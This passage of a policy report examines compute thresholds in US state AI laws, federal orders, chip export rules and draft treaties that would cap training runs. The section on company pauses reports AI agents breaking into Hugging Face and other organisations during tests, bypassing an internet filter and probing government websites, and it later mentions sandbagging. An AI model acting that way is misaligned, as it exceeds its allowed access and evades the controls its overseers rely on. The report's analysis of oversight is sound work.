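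The California, New York and Illinois laws add the compute used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so a modified copy of a model above 10^26 operations is also above 10^26. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute on the model. A university group that downloads such a model and fine-tunes it has not used that much itself. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not include this requirement and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". A court would probably exclude the university group under this wording too, but the group would have less to rely on.

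#### New York's college exemption

New York's amended RAISE Act kept the exemption for colleges but simplified it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the earlier version, under which accredited colleges and universities lost the exemption if they later transferred intellectual property rights to a commercial entity. That condition resembled the London parties' bar on economic influence.

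The final text omits this provision. The law, as codified in the New York State Senate's *Exceptions* (2026), does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they engage in academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing for research in New York. A university could now train a model under the exemption and later license it to a company. The company would take on any duties that arise from deploying the model, but nobody would have reviewed its training.

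The exemption depends on who does the research and where. It doesn't cover a college in New Jersey whose model operates partly in New York, or an independent non-profit laboratory in Manhattan. The phrase "to the extent" prevents a university from using its status to cover a commercial service. It also means that someone must separate the university's academic research from its other work, and the text provides no procedure for doing so in advance.

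New York comes closest to making development itself conditional. Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of their share of the regulator's costs. The requirement works as a register rather than a permit. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact people, but not the planned training run, and the section sets no test of safety or scientific merit.

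Mondaq describes the original text as covering models made by distillation, which uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The final text covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer can therefore distil a covered model into a smaller one that falls below the threshold, unless a regulator also counts the compute used to train the larger model.

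#### Illinois and California

Illinois adopted its law in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that legislators modelled it substantially on the other two. It mainly adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, who gets access to unredacted documents and checks whether a large developer has complied with the framework and reporting duties. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework and audit duties start a year later.

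In all three states, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, except when the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Illinois adds "researching" to the exception, so a developer there can give university scientists access to an unreleased model without first publishing a deployment report.

California has no exemption for universities, and none appears among the definitions and main duties in Illinois. The rules place little burden on scientists at present. A small institute that trained a frontier model would mostly have to publish basic facts when it deployed the model and report serious incidents. A rich private university that did the same could face more duties, because its yearly revenue can exceed $500 million. The Illinois definition of a "person" includes corporations, associations and other non-governmental organisations, which seems broad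 enough to make such a university a large frontier developer. It would then need a framework and an auditor. A training run of 10^26 operations costs tens of millions of dollars, so this is unlikely to happen to any university soon.

The states can revise their definitions, though not quickly. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold meets those criteria better than a test of capability. Because the department can only recommend changes, a new threshold still needs a new statute.

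The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a de facto national standard because leading developers operate in all three states. The laws require developers to disclose risks and keep their own promises, but let them decide whether to train a model.

### Two federal orders

The federal government once regulated training more directly. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government when they were training, or planned to train, certain powerful models. They also had to report how they protected the models and what safety tests had found. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

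The order also had a second entry, for hardware. Owners had to report a cluster of connected chips in one data centre if its theoretical speed reached 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at the rate used earlier for Meta's chips. Such a cluster, running without interruption or loss, would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. An authority could check the two entries against each other, since it would know where the large clusters were and could ask their owners what they were training.

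In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports on training runs above the threshold, including runs planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposal. The order had no research exemption, but it imposed only a reporting duty.

A June 2026 order designates frontier models by what they can do rather than by a FLOP count. Capability is a closer measure of danger, and a developer cannot escape designation by training a capable model with little compute. But before a training run, a developer can only guess whether the resulting model will be designated. Capability is therefore a better basis for duties on security, access and release than for a permit to begin training.

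### From model parameters to rented chips

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required export licences for advanced chips worldwide. Freshfields' *AI Models, Chips, and Data Centers Targeted by Expansive US Export Control* (2025) explains that exporters would also have needed a licence to send the parameters of a closed model (one whose parameters are unpublished) to another country if training had taken more than 10^26 operations.

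The rule did not control closed models that were less powerful than the best published one, so its threshold would have risen without amendment as published models improved. This would have limited the number of covered models, but it also meant that a developer could have loosened the control on other developers' closed models by publishing the most powerful model yet.

The Commerce Department suspended enforcement of its earlier rule in May 2025 and formally rescinded it with a new rule in November 2026 (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). The rescission also ended the control on model parameters. The department replaced the worldwide chip licence with more targeted ones (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

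#### Who may use the chips

The new rule covers remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data centre. Since 2023, American export rules had stopped companies based in China from buying the most advanced chips, even through subsidiaries abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that the rules applied to those subsidiaries. Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore.

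A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The rule covers 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed that allows for the size of the numbers a chip handles:

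TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 15,832 TPP. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips exceed the limit. The diffusion rule had allowed a customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The new limit is less than half of that, but it applies to the access a data centre provides rather than to shipments to a buyer.

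TPP measures speed, so it does not show how much training a customer does. At 40 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. They would reach 10^23 FLOP in about four days and 10^25 in about 13 months, but would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. A company could therefore rent slightly less than the limit and, in just over a year, train a model that the EU would presume to pose systemic risk. Renting 800 H100s for one afternoon would require a licence even if the customer trained nothing.

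The department adds up capacity across "linked" data centres as well as within one building. Sites are linked if they share resources and workloads as a single pool, and Holland & Knight stress that a digital connection is enough. This prevents a customer from dividing one large training run between several small sites, but it would not obviously prevent a company from running separate experiments at unconnected sites that are each below the limit.

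If a data centre starts serving covered companies above the limit after it has installed the chips, the change counts as a new transfer that needs authorisation, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to such companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence. The rule does not define "significant", but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that the department means the 12 million limit.

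#### What the chip rule leaves out

The rule's one notable exemption from the data-centre limit is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content to users. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that use, and the exporter must report the arrangement. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. Research has no exemption, so if a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s to model proteins, its supplier or data centre needs a licence that would not be required if the company used them to recommend videos. The department reviews applications case by case and could approve the protein work.

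Training matters in one case, where the requirement, according to Holland & Knight, extends to a data centre whose customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains models for a restricted company. A supplier therefore has to know who its customer's customers are and something about what they do. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the department presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use. This shifts responsibility for checking to chip sellers, which have a strong reason to ask because they could lose the right to export.

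The National Law Review article notes that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not left the country. American developers can also train models of any size at home. The rule thus regulates who gets large amounts of computing capacity abroad, and a company it covers can run the same training code on the same number of chips as one it does not.

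The new rule's legal basis is uncertain. The department had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no chip, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that the department had also supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress did not pass the bill. The department now argues that part of the restriction has existed since 2023, because the older rule already covered chips exported for a data centre in which a restricted company used more than half the capacity. Companies that read the older rule differently may have to report themselves. Comments on the new rule are open until 19 January 2027.

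### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

The two companies' pauses came after accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly.

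OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic also halted cyber evaluations by outside parties.

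A wider pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed an internet filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

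| Pause | Activity it covered | Activity outside its wording | Return to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models | Pre-training; reinforcement learning for other purposes | After two weeks |
| OpenAI, one planned run | Its largest frontier reinforcement learning run | Other runs, unless another pause covered them | 28 August |
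| Anthropic, described in August | Higher-risk training environments | Lower-risk environments | After several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and inference with tool use, on its most capable models | Less capable models; perhaps work without tools | When OpenAI is confident of additional safeguards |

These descriptions list activities, and they identify danger in ways a compute threshold cannot. A small reinforcement learning run in which a model can reach real computers may be riskier than a much larger pre-training run on stored text. The companies could tell the two apart because they knew the stage of training, the environment, the tools and the model. An outside regulator would need the same information.

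The wording also shows how hard it is to write a list that outsiders can enforce. "Deployment-focused" depends on purpose, so a team could continue similar work by describing it as research. Outsiders would need a published scale to apply "higher-risk". In OpenAI's September statement, "with tool-use" may qualify training, evaluation and inference, or only inference. If it qualifies all three, pre-training without tools could continue. If it qualifies only inference, all other training of the most capable models had to stop. Press reports treated the statement as a pause in training OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI presumably knew what it meant, but a company bound by the same words in a statute would have good reason to choose the reading that restricts it less.

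The pauses had a similar effect to an exemption for science. Research outside the description of the paused work could continue, including safety research on smaller models, and the company itself decided what qualified. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI had paused internal work on its Astra model unless that work met strengthened controls. This more conditional arrangement was close to a permit exception, but the applicant and the assessor belonged to the same company.

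State incident-reporting rules might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. California defines a critical incident as one that causes death or injury in specified ways, causes catastrophic harm, or involves a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An attack on another company's computers during a test could do real damage without meeting any of these conditions. The legislature wrote the conditions to cover very large harms, while the companies reacted to smaller failures that suggested their controls were not working.

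State law could make a company's own list binding. Large developers in California and New York must follow the frameworks they publish, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a developer committed in its framework to stop tool-based training after an agent escaped its test environment, failing to stop would break the law. The developer could still change the framework if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

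## How well training compute measures the activity of concern

Most of the laws described so far use a FLOP total to identify AI development, although the companies that paused training in 2026 described the work in other terms. A FLOP total is a good legal trigger only if developers who do the same work get the same total, and if higher totals correspond to more dangerous models. Both conditions roughly hold, but the second holds less well than when the European Union and the United States chose their thresholds.

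### What counts towards the total

The European Commission (2025) set out detailed counting rules in the annex to its July guidelines. A provider should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities when applying the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower rule. It counts only two things, updates to the final model's parameters and the production of training material that depends on the model's current state and would be of little use for training another model.

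| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in low-precision number formats | Count like any others | Count like any others |
| Attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning | Not named, but the general rule seems to cover them | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other developers could reuse the data |
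| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count if other developers could reuse the data |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Does not count | Does not count if that model stays fixed |
| Failed or exploratory experiments | Do not count if only people learn from them | Do not count |

Halving the bits in each number roughly doubles the operations a chip can perform per second, so a cluster that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers reaches a compute threshold in about half the time. Erben and colleagues defend counting operations equally in all number formats, arguing that models trained with the same FLOP in different formats differ only marginally in ability. The American chip rule multiplies operations per second by the bits in each number, so the same switch leaves a chip's rating roughly unchanged.

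Some experimental models use one-bit numbers and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that, for these models, the six in the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens) could fall to 0.16. A run with the parameters and tokens of Llama 3.1 405B would then count as 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25. However, they derived the 0.16 from the energy the operations use, not from the number of operations. Additions still count under a rule that treats all operations equally, so a drafter who adopted 0.16 would greatly undercount the operations used to train such models.

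In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts, called rollouts, can use far more compute than the updates that follow. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to train on it, so a rule that counted only the training step would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. The effect is smaller but still large for language models. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If a developer generates ten attempts for each one it trains on, generation accounts for 20 of the 26 operations per active parameter for each token used in training.

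Synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has generated, raises a similar question. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the threshold. If the data are public, none of that compute counts, because nobody can reliably tell synthetic data from other public text. A developer just above the threshold could apparently fall below it by publishing its synthetic data. Erben and colleagues also point out that a developer who buys synthetic data may be unable to find out how much compute was used to generate it. The public dataset Ultrafeedback, for example, drew on 17 models, many of them closed.

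When a smaller model is distilled from a fixed larger one, neither set of rules counts the compute that trained the larger model, but the larger model may still have to process the training text. If an 8-billion-parameter model learns from Llama 3.1 405B over 15 trillion tokens, training the small model takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and running the large one over the same text takes 1.2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count both, which puts the small model above the EU threshold. With only 1 trillion tokens, the total would be about 8.6 × 10^23, below the threshold.

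The question Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about interrupted runs matters less than it might seem, because developers save copies of the model often and usually lose little work when hardware fails. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced Llama 3's training efficiency by about 1 percent. Abandoned experiments can use much more compute than failures waste, and leaving them out of the count benefits scientists, who run many.

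The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used slightly more than 10^25. This error is tolerable if a developer that crosses the threshold must notify a regulator and test the model. Under a ban, developers and inspectors could disagree about whether a run was legal even if both acted honestly. An AI treaty could overlook slight, unintended breaches, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do for nuclear tests.

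### Two hundred small runs

Scientists who want to know how a training method performs usually train many models, varying the data, the size or one detail of the method. A project might consist of 200 runs, each training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens:

one run: 6 × (1.5 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 9 × 10^21 FLOP

whole project: 200 × 9 × 10^21 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would finish one run in about six hours and the project in 52 days. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, using the chips would cost about $6,300 per run and $1.3 million in total.

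Suppose a law requires a permit for training above 10^24 FLOP. The scientists need a permit if the threshold applies to a project's total compute, but not if it applies to single runs, because each run uses less than 1 percent of that amount. If the threshold applies to everything an organisation trains in a year, a university with fifty groups using 4 × 10^22 FLOP each would need a permit, because together they use 2 × 10^24 FLOP, although no group comes close to the threshold.

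If a rule counts each run separately, a developer can stay under its threshold by stopping a long run, saving the model and calling the continuation a new run. A cumulative rule prevents this by adding up all the training behind the final parameters. The last model would have a total of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP if each of the 200 runs continued from the one before, but no model would exceed 9 × 10^21 FLOP if each run started afresh. This distinction suits a law concerned with capable models, since 200 separate small models are not equivalent to one large one.

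A law aimed at algorithmic progress would need a different unit. Running two hundred small comparisons is a good way to discover a more efficient training method, which could then make many later runs more capable. Counting by project would cover that work, but also ordinary studies of data quality or bias, and somebody would have to decide where one project ends and the next begins.

Developers can also train models separately and then combine them. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, processes each token with only a few of its component networks. Erben and colleagues would provisionally count only the compute of such a model's largest pre-trained component, so a model with ten components of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would stay below the EU threshold. The Commission would count all ten, for a total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues saw no evidence that developers were hiding compute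 this way and would reconsider if they started. For a ban, the Commission's rule is safer, because the loophole in the other rule is easy to see and a developer refused permission for one large run would have a reason to use it.

### How quickly a fixed threshold weakens

Even if everyone counts alike, a given amount of compute produces more capable models each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it has fallen tenfold after t years, when g^t = 10:

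t = ln 10 / ln g

Estimates of g differ widely, partly because researchers measure different things.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Method | Time to fall tenfold | Compute needed after two years for a capability that took 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 times | Compare language models' prediction errors by date and scale | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| About 6 times | Combine many benchmarks into one capability scale | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^23 |
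| 16 times | Track the least compute that reaches a given benchmark score | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | The same approach, with different analytical choices | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The lowest figure comes from researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI. Their dataset, which Erben and colleagues reproduce, covers 231 language models. The Epoch AI researchers fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger models and more data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months. The plausible range was 5 to 14 months, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. Prediction error captures improvements in pre-training well but misses much of what post-training adds.

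Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, reflect gains from post-training, so the higher estimates may be closer to what a regulator cares about. But training on similar questions also raises scores. On the highest estimate, a single server with eight H100s could train a model to match a two-year-old 10^25 FLOP model in about ten days. The new model is more likely to match the older one's benchmark scores than everything it could do.

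The highest estimates also include gains from distillation, which are available only once somebody has trained a larger model. If a treaty stopped large training runs everywhere, developers would have no new large models to distil, and the compute needed for a given capability might fall more slowly. They could still distil models published before the treaty.

None of these rates is a reliable forecast. Erben and colleagues note that testing algorithmic efficiency at the largest scales is prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. They ask whether regulators could fund their own experiments, removing one improvement at a time to measure its effect. Without such evidence, if a treaty body updated its threshold by formula, the threshold could be wrong by a factor of ten within a year or two.

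Whether a threshold should be raised or lowered depends on the law's aim. Erben and colleagues want to identify the most advanced models of the day, and they judge that training compute is still growing faster than algorithms are improving, so they recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26. If the compute used in the largest runs grows four- to five-fold a year, a threshold that follows those runs would rise from 10^25 to between 1.6 and 2.5 × 10^26 in two years. A threshold that follows a fixed capability would fall to about 10^24 over the same period, even on the table's slowest estimate of algorithmic progress.

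A ban meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach has to lower its compute threshold as the compute needed for that capability falls. A threshold that started at 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^22 after about four years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and in less than two years if it fell sixteenfold a year. At that level the ban would cover DatologyAI's 3-billion-parameter run, which is within reach of many university groups. A size limit that spares most research when a treaty takes effect may therefore spare much less a few years later.

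### How many models exceed the thresholds

Only a handful of models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023. Epoch AI counted more than 30 by mid-2025. Erben and colleagues extrapolated from Epoch's data to August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026, and their estimates across the three dates ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 with more than 10^26. The top of the first range is less than a sixth of the highest number in the other forecast, even though it is for a date more than two years later. An agency could not sensibly plan its staffing from forecasts this far apart. But both suggest that a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP will cover far more models than the ten to twenty that Erben and colleagues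 want regulators to examine. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests the same for 10^26.

A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models steadier. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a law covering models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Erben and colleagues warn that a relative threshold would make it harder for developers to plan, and that a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose its largest run. In a permit system, one company's very large run could also free all its smaller competitors from needing permission.

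### Capable models with less training compute

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. More pre-training reliably produced a more capable model. Developers now also rely on distillation, synthetic data and post-training for reasoning. These can make a model much more capable, but regulators often fail to count them.

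Erben and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics test on which models once needed about 34 billion parameters to answer 80 percent of the questions correctly. Researchers later raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45 to 68 percent by fine-tuning it on good synthetic data, which added only about 2 percent to its training compute. Small models trained this way still seem less flexible across subjects than large ones, so the result is better evidence about narrow skills than about general ability.

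OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute, but outside estimates suggest that the model, released in August 2025, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 still did better on most reasoning and coding tests, probably because OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. A threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the stronger model. This does not show that compute has stopped mattering, since a company can later apply the same methods to a larger model.

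Developers can also improve results after training, by letting a model reason for longer or by generating many answers and selecting the best. With some techniques, a user can make up for a roughly tenfold reduction in training compute by using ten or more times as much compute on each answer. That is expensive for a company serving millions of people, but much less of an obstacle for someone who needs a few good answers to a dangerous question. Erben and colleagues consider the compute used to generate answers outside the scope of a threshold for model developers, unless it is used during training.

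A compute threshold set for general models is a poor guide to what a specialised biology model can do. By the usual formula, Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and about 9 trillion tokens of DNA, took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took around 3 × 10^21. Both are below 10^25. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues identified narrow, low-compute models with dangerous capabilities as a limit of compute governance. The revoked American order had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained on biological data, which would cover Evo 2 but not AlphaFold 2. That threshold would not distinguish a harmless model of plant genes from a model of human viruses, so an entry for biology would have to describe the data as well as the compute.

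### The dispute over compute thresholds

The AI researcher Sara Hooker published a broad critique of compute thresholds in 2024. As Erben and colleagues summarise it, she argued that the relationship between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable, that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific basis, and that the rules ignore data quality and better methods. She also expected fixed thresholds to become obsolete quickly.

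Erben and colleagues accept much of this. They reply that the Commission can designate a small but capable model whatever its training compute, and they propose that a permanent expert body keep the threshold under review so that it does not become obsolete. They also say that compute-based regulation would become ineffective if companies could keep improving the same pre-trained models through post-training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but the training of GPT-5 suggests that companies can at least move in that direction for one generation.

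Heim and Koessler defend the threshold only as an initial filter, and they want regulators to update it and add other measures. In a summary of the paper, they say compute is "currently" the most suitable metric for this filter. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that waiting to measure capabilities directly is too risky because someone may already have stolen the model by then.

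Hooker's objections are therefore weaker against the AI Act than against a ban based on compute alone, which would stop a harmless run above the threshold and allow a dangerous one below it. Belfield suggests that notification could develop into risk assessment and then approval before training, as with some high-risk biological experiments. Developers planning runs above the FLOP threshold would then have to apply, and an assessor would decide whether each run goes ahead.

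### Regulating firms instead

The spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed would avoid most of these counting problems. A law with this trigger would cover any company above it, whether the company trained one large model or 200 small ones, and whether it bought its synthetic data or generated it. It would have applied to OpenAI for both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The law could also require a company to manage the risks of its whole research programme, including models it never releases.

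Much of the case for regulating firms depends on frontier development staying concentrated in a few of them. Belfield expected that regulators could focus on five to ten companies. By his figures, GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a run 10,000 times larger is possible by 2030, which no academic group or start-up could afford. He acknowledges that large algorithmic improvements or advances in distributed training would weaken this argument. A small company could then reproduce an older frontier capability without reaching the spending trigger.

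A spending trigger also has measurement problems. The law would have to say whether salaries, rented chips, failed experiments and payments to contractors count, and how to treat subsidiaries. The same questions arise if the trigger is the cost of a single run. Erben and colleagues add that the compute a fixed sum buys grows about 1.35-fold a year, or tenfold in 7.7 years. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress a year, the capability that sum buys grows as if compute had increased about fourfold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months.

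Firm-based regulation suits continuing duties such as security, internal controls and incident reporting. It works less well for banning an activity, because small organisations can still carry out the same training run, and a large company's scientists have no exemption for harmless experiments unless the law adds one.

### Capability tests and combined triggers

Many developers would prefer to rely on capabilities rather than compute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* describes compute as a useful proxy until better measures are ready, and as one of several possible triggers for testing a model. The Forum is an industry body whose members would benefit from a rule that exempted large but harmless models, but capability is also a more direct measure of danger than compute.

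Capability tests are hard to turn into law. Results can change with the wording of a question, and a model may fail only because the testers did not know how to draw out an ability. A developer can also train or instruct a model to do badly, which is known as sandbagging. Erben and colleagues suggest using varied benchmarks with standard instructions. This would reduce these problems, but an authority would still have nothing to test before a training run starts.

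Companies already use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that these thresholds indicate when a model needs closer inspection or stronger safeguards. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) discusses how developers consider planned increases in model size and early signs of new abilities when choosing which training runs need more extensive evaluation. A regulator could adapt this approach by approving a run in stages. The developer would pause at agreed points, test a saved copy of the model, and continue only if the results stayed within the permit. This reduces the need to predict the finished model's abilities, but it works only if tests on a partly trained model give useful results.

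How a law combines its triggers affects research as much as the triggers themselves. California applies most of its duties only to developers with both a high compute total and high revenue, which exempts nearly all academic work but also exempts a small company with a very large model. The EU requires only a compute total or a designation, which can cover a small dangerous model but gives developers less certainty. A permit system would probably work better with a compute threshold that most researchers can check for themselves, plus a narrow power to add lower-compute activities, such as fine-tuning a biology model on human viruses. Scientists below the threshold would need to check a short list, and the authority would not have to lower the threshold for everyone each time it found a dangerous small run.

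## Draft treaties that cap training runs

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties that would forbid training runs above a certain size, which no AI law in force does. No state has adopted one. Most of the drafters fear that companies will build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at every mental task) before anyone knows how to control it. The compute limits they propose differ widely, and the effects on scientists depend largely on each treaty's definitions and exceptions.

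### Limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set compute thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the lowest threshold for a ban. It is a full treaty text with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, set the highest. The table adds an earlier draft by Miotti, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

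| Draft | Ban on training above | Regulation from | Rule for chip clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | States report "large concentrations" |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
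| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence from 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

The third row needs a qualification because *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 FLOP as an example of a ceiling that triggers "higher scrutiny", which is weaker than a ban. However, the proposed system is designed to stop runs above whatever limit governments choose.

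A limit on cluster speed can matter more than a limit on total compute. *A Narrow Path* would cap clusters at 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, a cluster at that ceiling would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. At the same utilization, a cluster at Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s would take nine and a half months.

The drafts also count operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers now train mostly with shorter number formats, so on a literal reading much modern training would not count. Scher and colleagues take either the number of operations in the format used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the total by switching to a shorter format.

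### The ban and the post-training limit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows anyone to carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and larger runs are illegal. At the price of computing that Heim and Koessler assumed, a run costs about $7,000 at the approval threshold and about $700,000 at the threshold for the ban.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Their ban starts slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used for its V3 model, which leaves a margin for algorithmic progress. They would have preferred to limit capabilities, but nobody can measure them in advance.

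By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. The draft lets people keep using these models, since many are public and nobody could recall every copy, but it bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, so if a fifth of that was post-training, repeating that post-training would use eight times the limit.

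The definitions leave it unclear how the rules apply to some common research practices. A "training run" includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", in which a developer trains many versions of a model to find the best settings. If the agency treated the project of 200 small runs described earlier as one search, its total of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP would make it illegal, although no single run would need approval. The draft also does not specify whether successive runs on the same model count toward one total. If they do not, a developer could keep each run below 10^22 FLOP and continue improving the model without review.

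### Sixteen H100s for a week

Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents may stay outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, using 8-bit numbers at 50 percent of peak speed. Since 8-bit numbers double the chip's speed, this amounts to full use of its 16-bit speed:

10^22 ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

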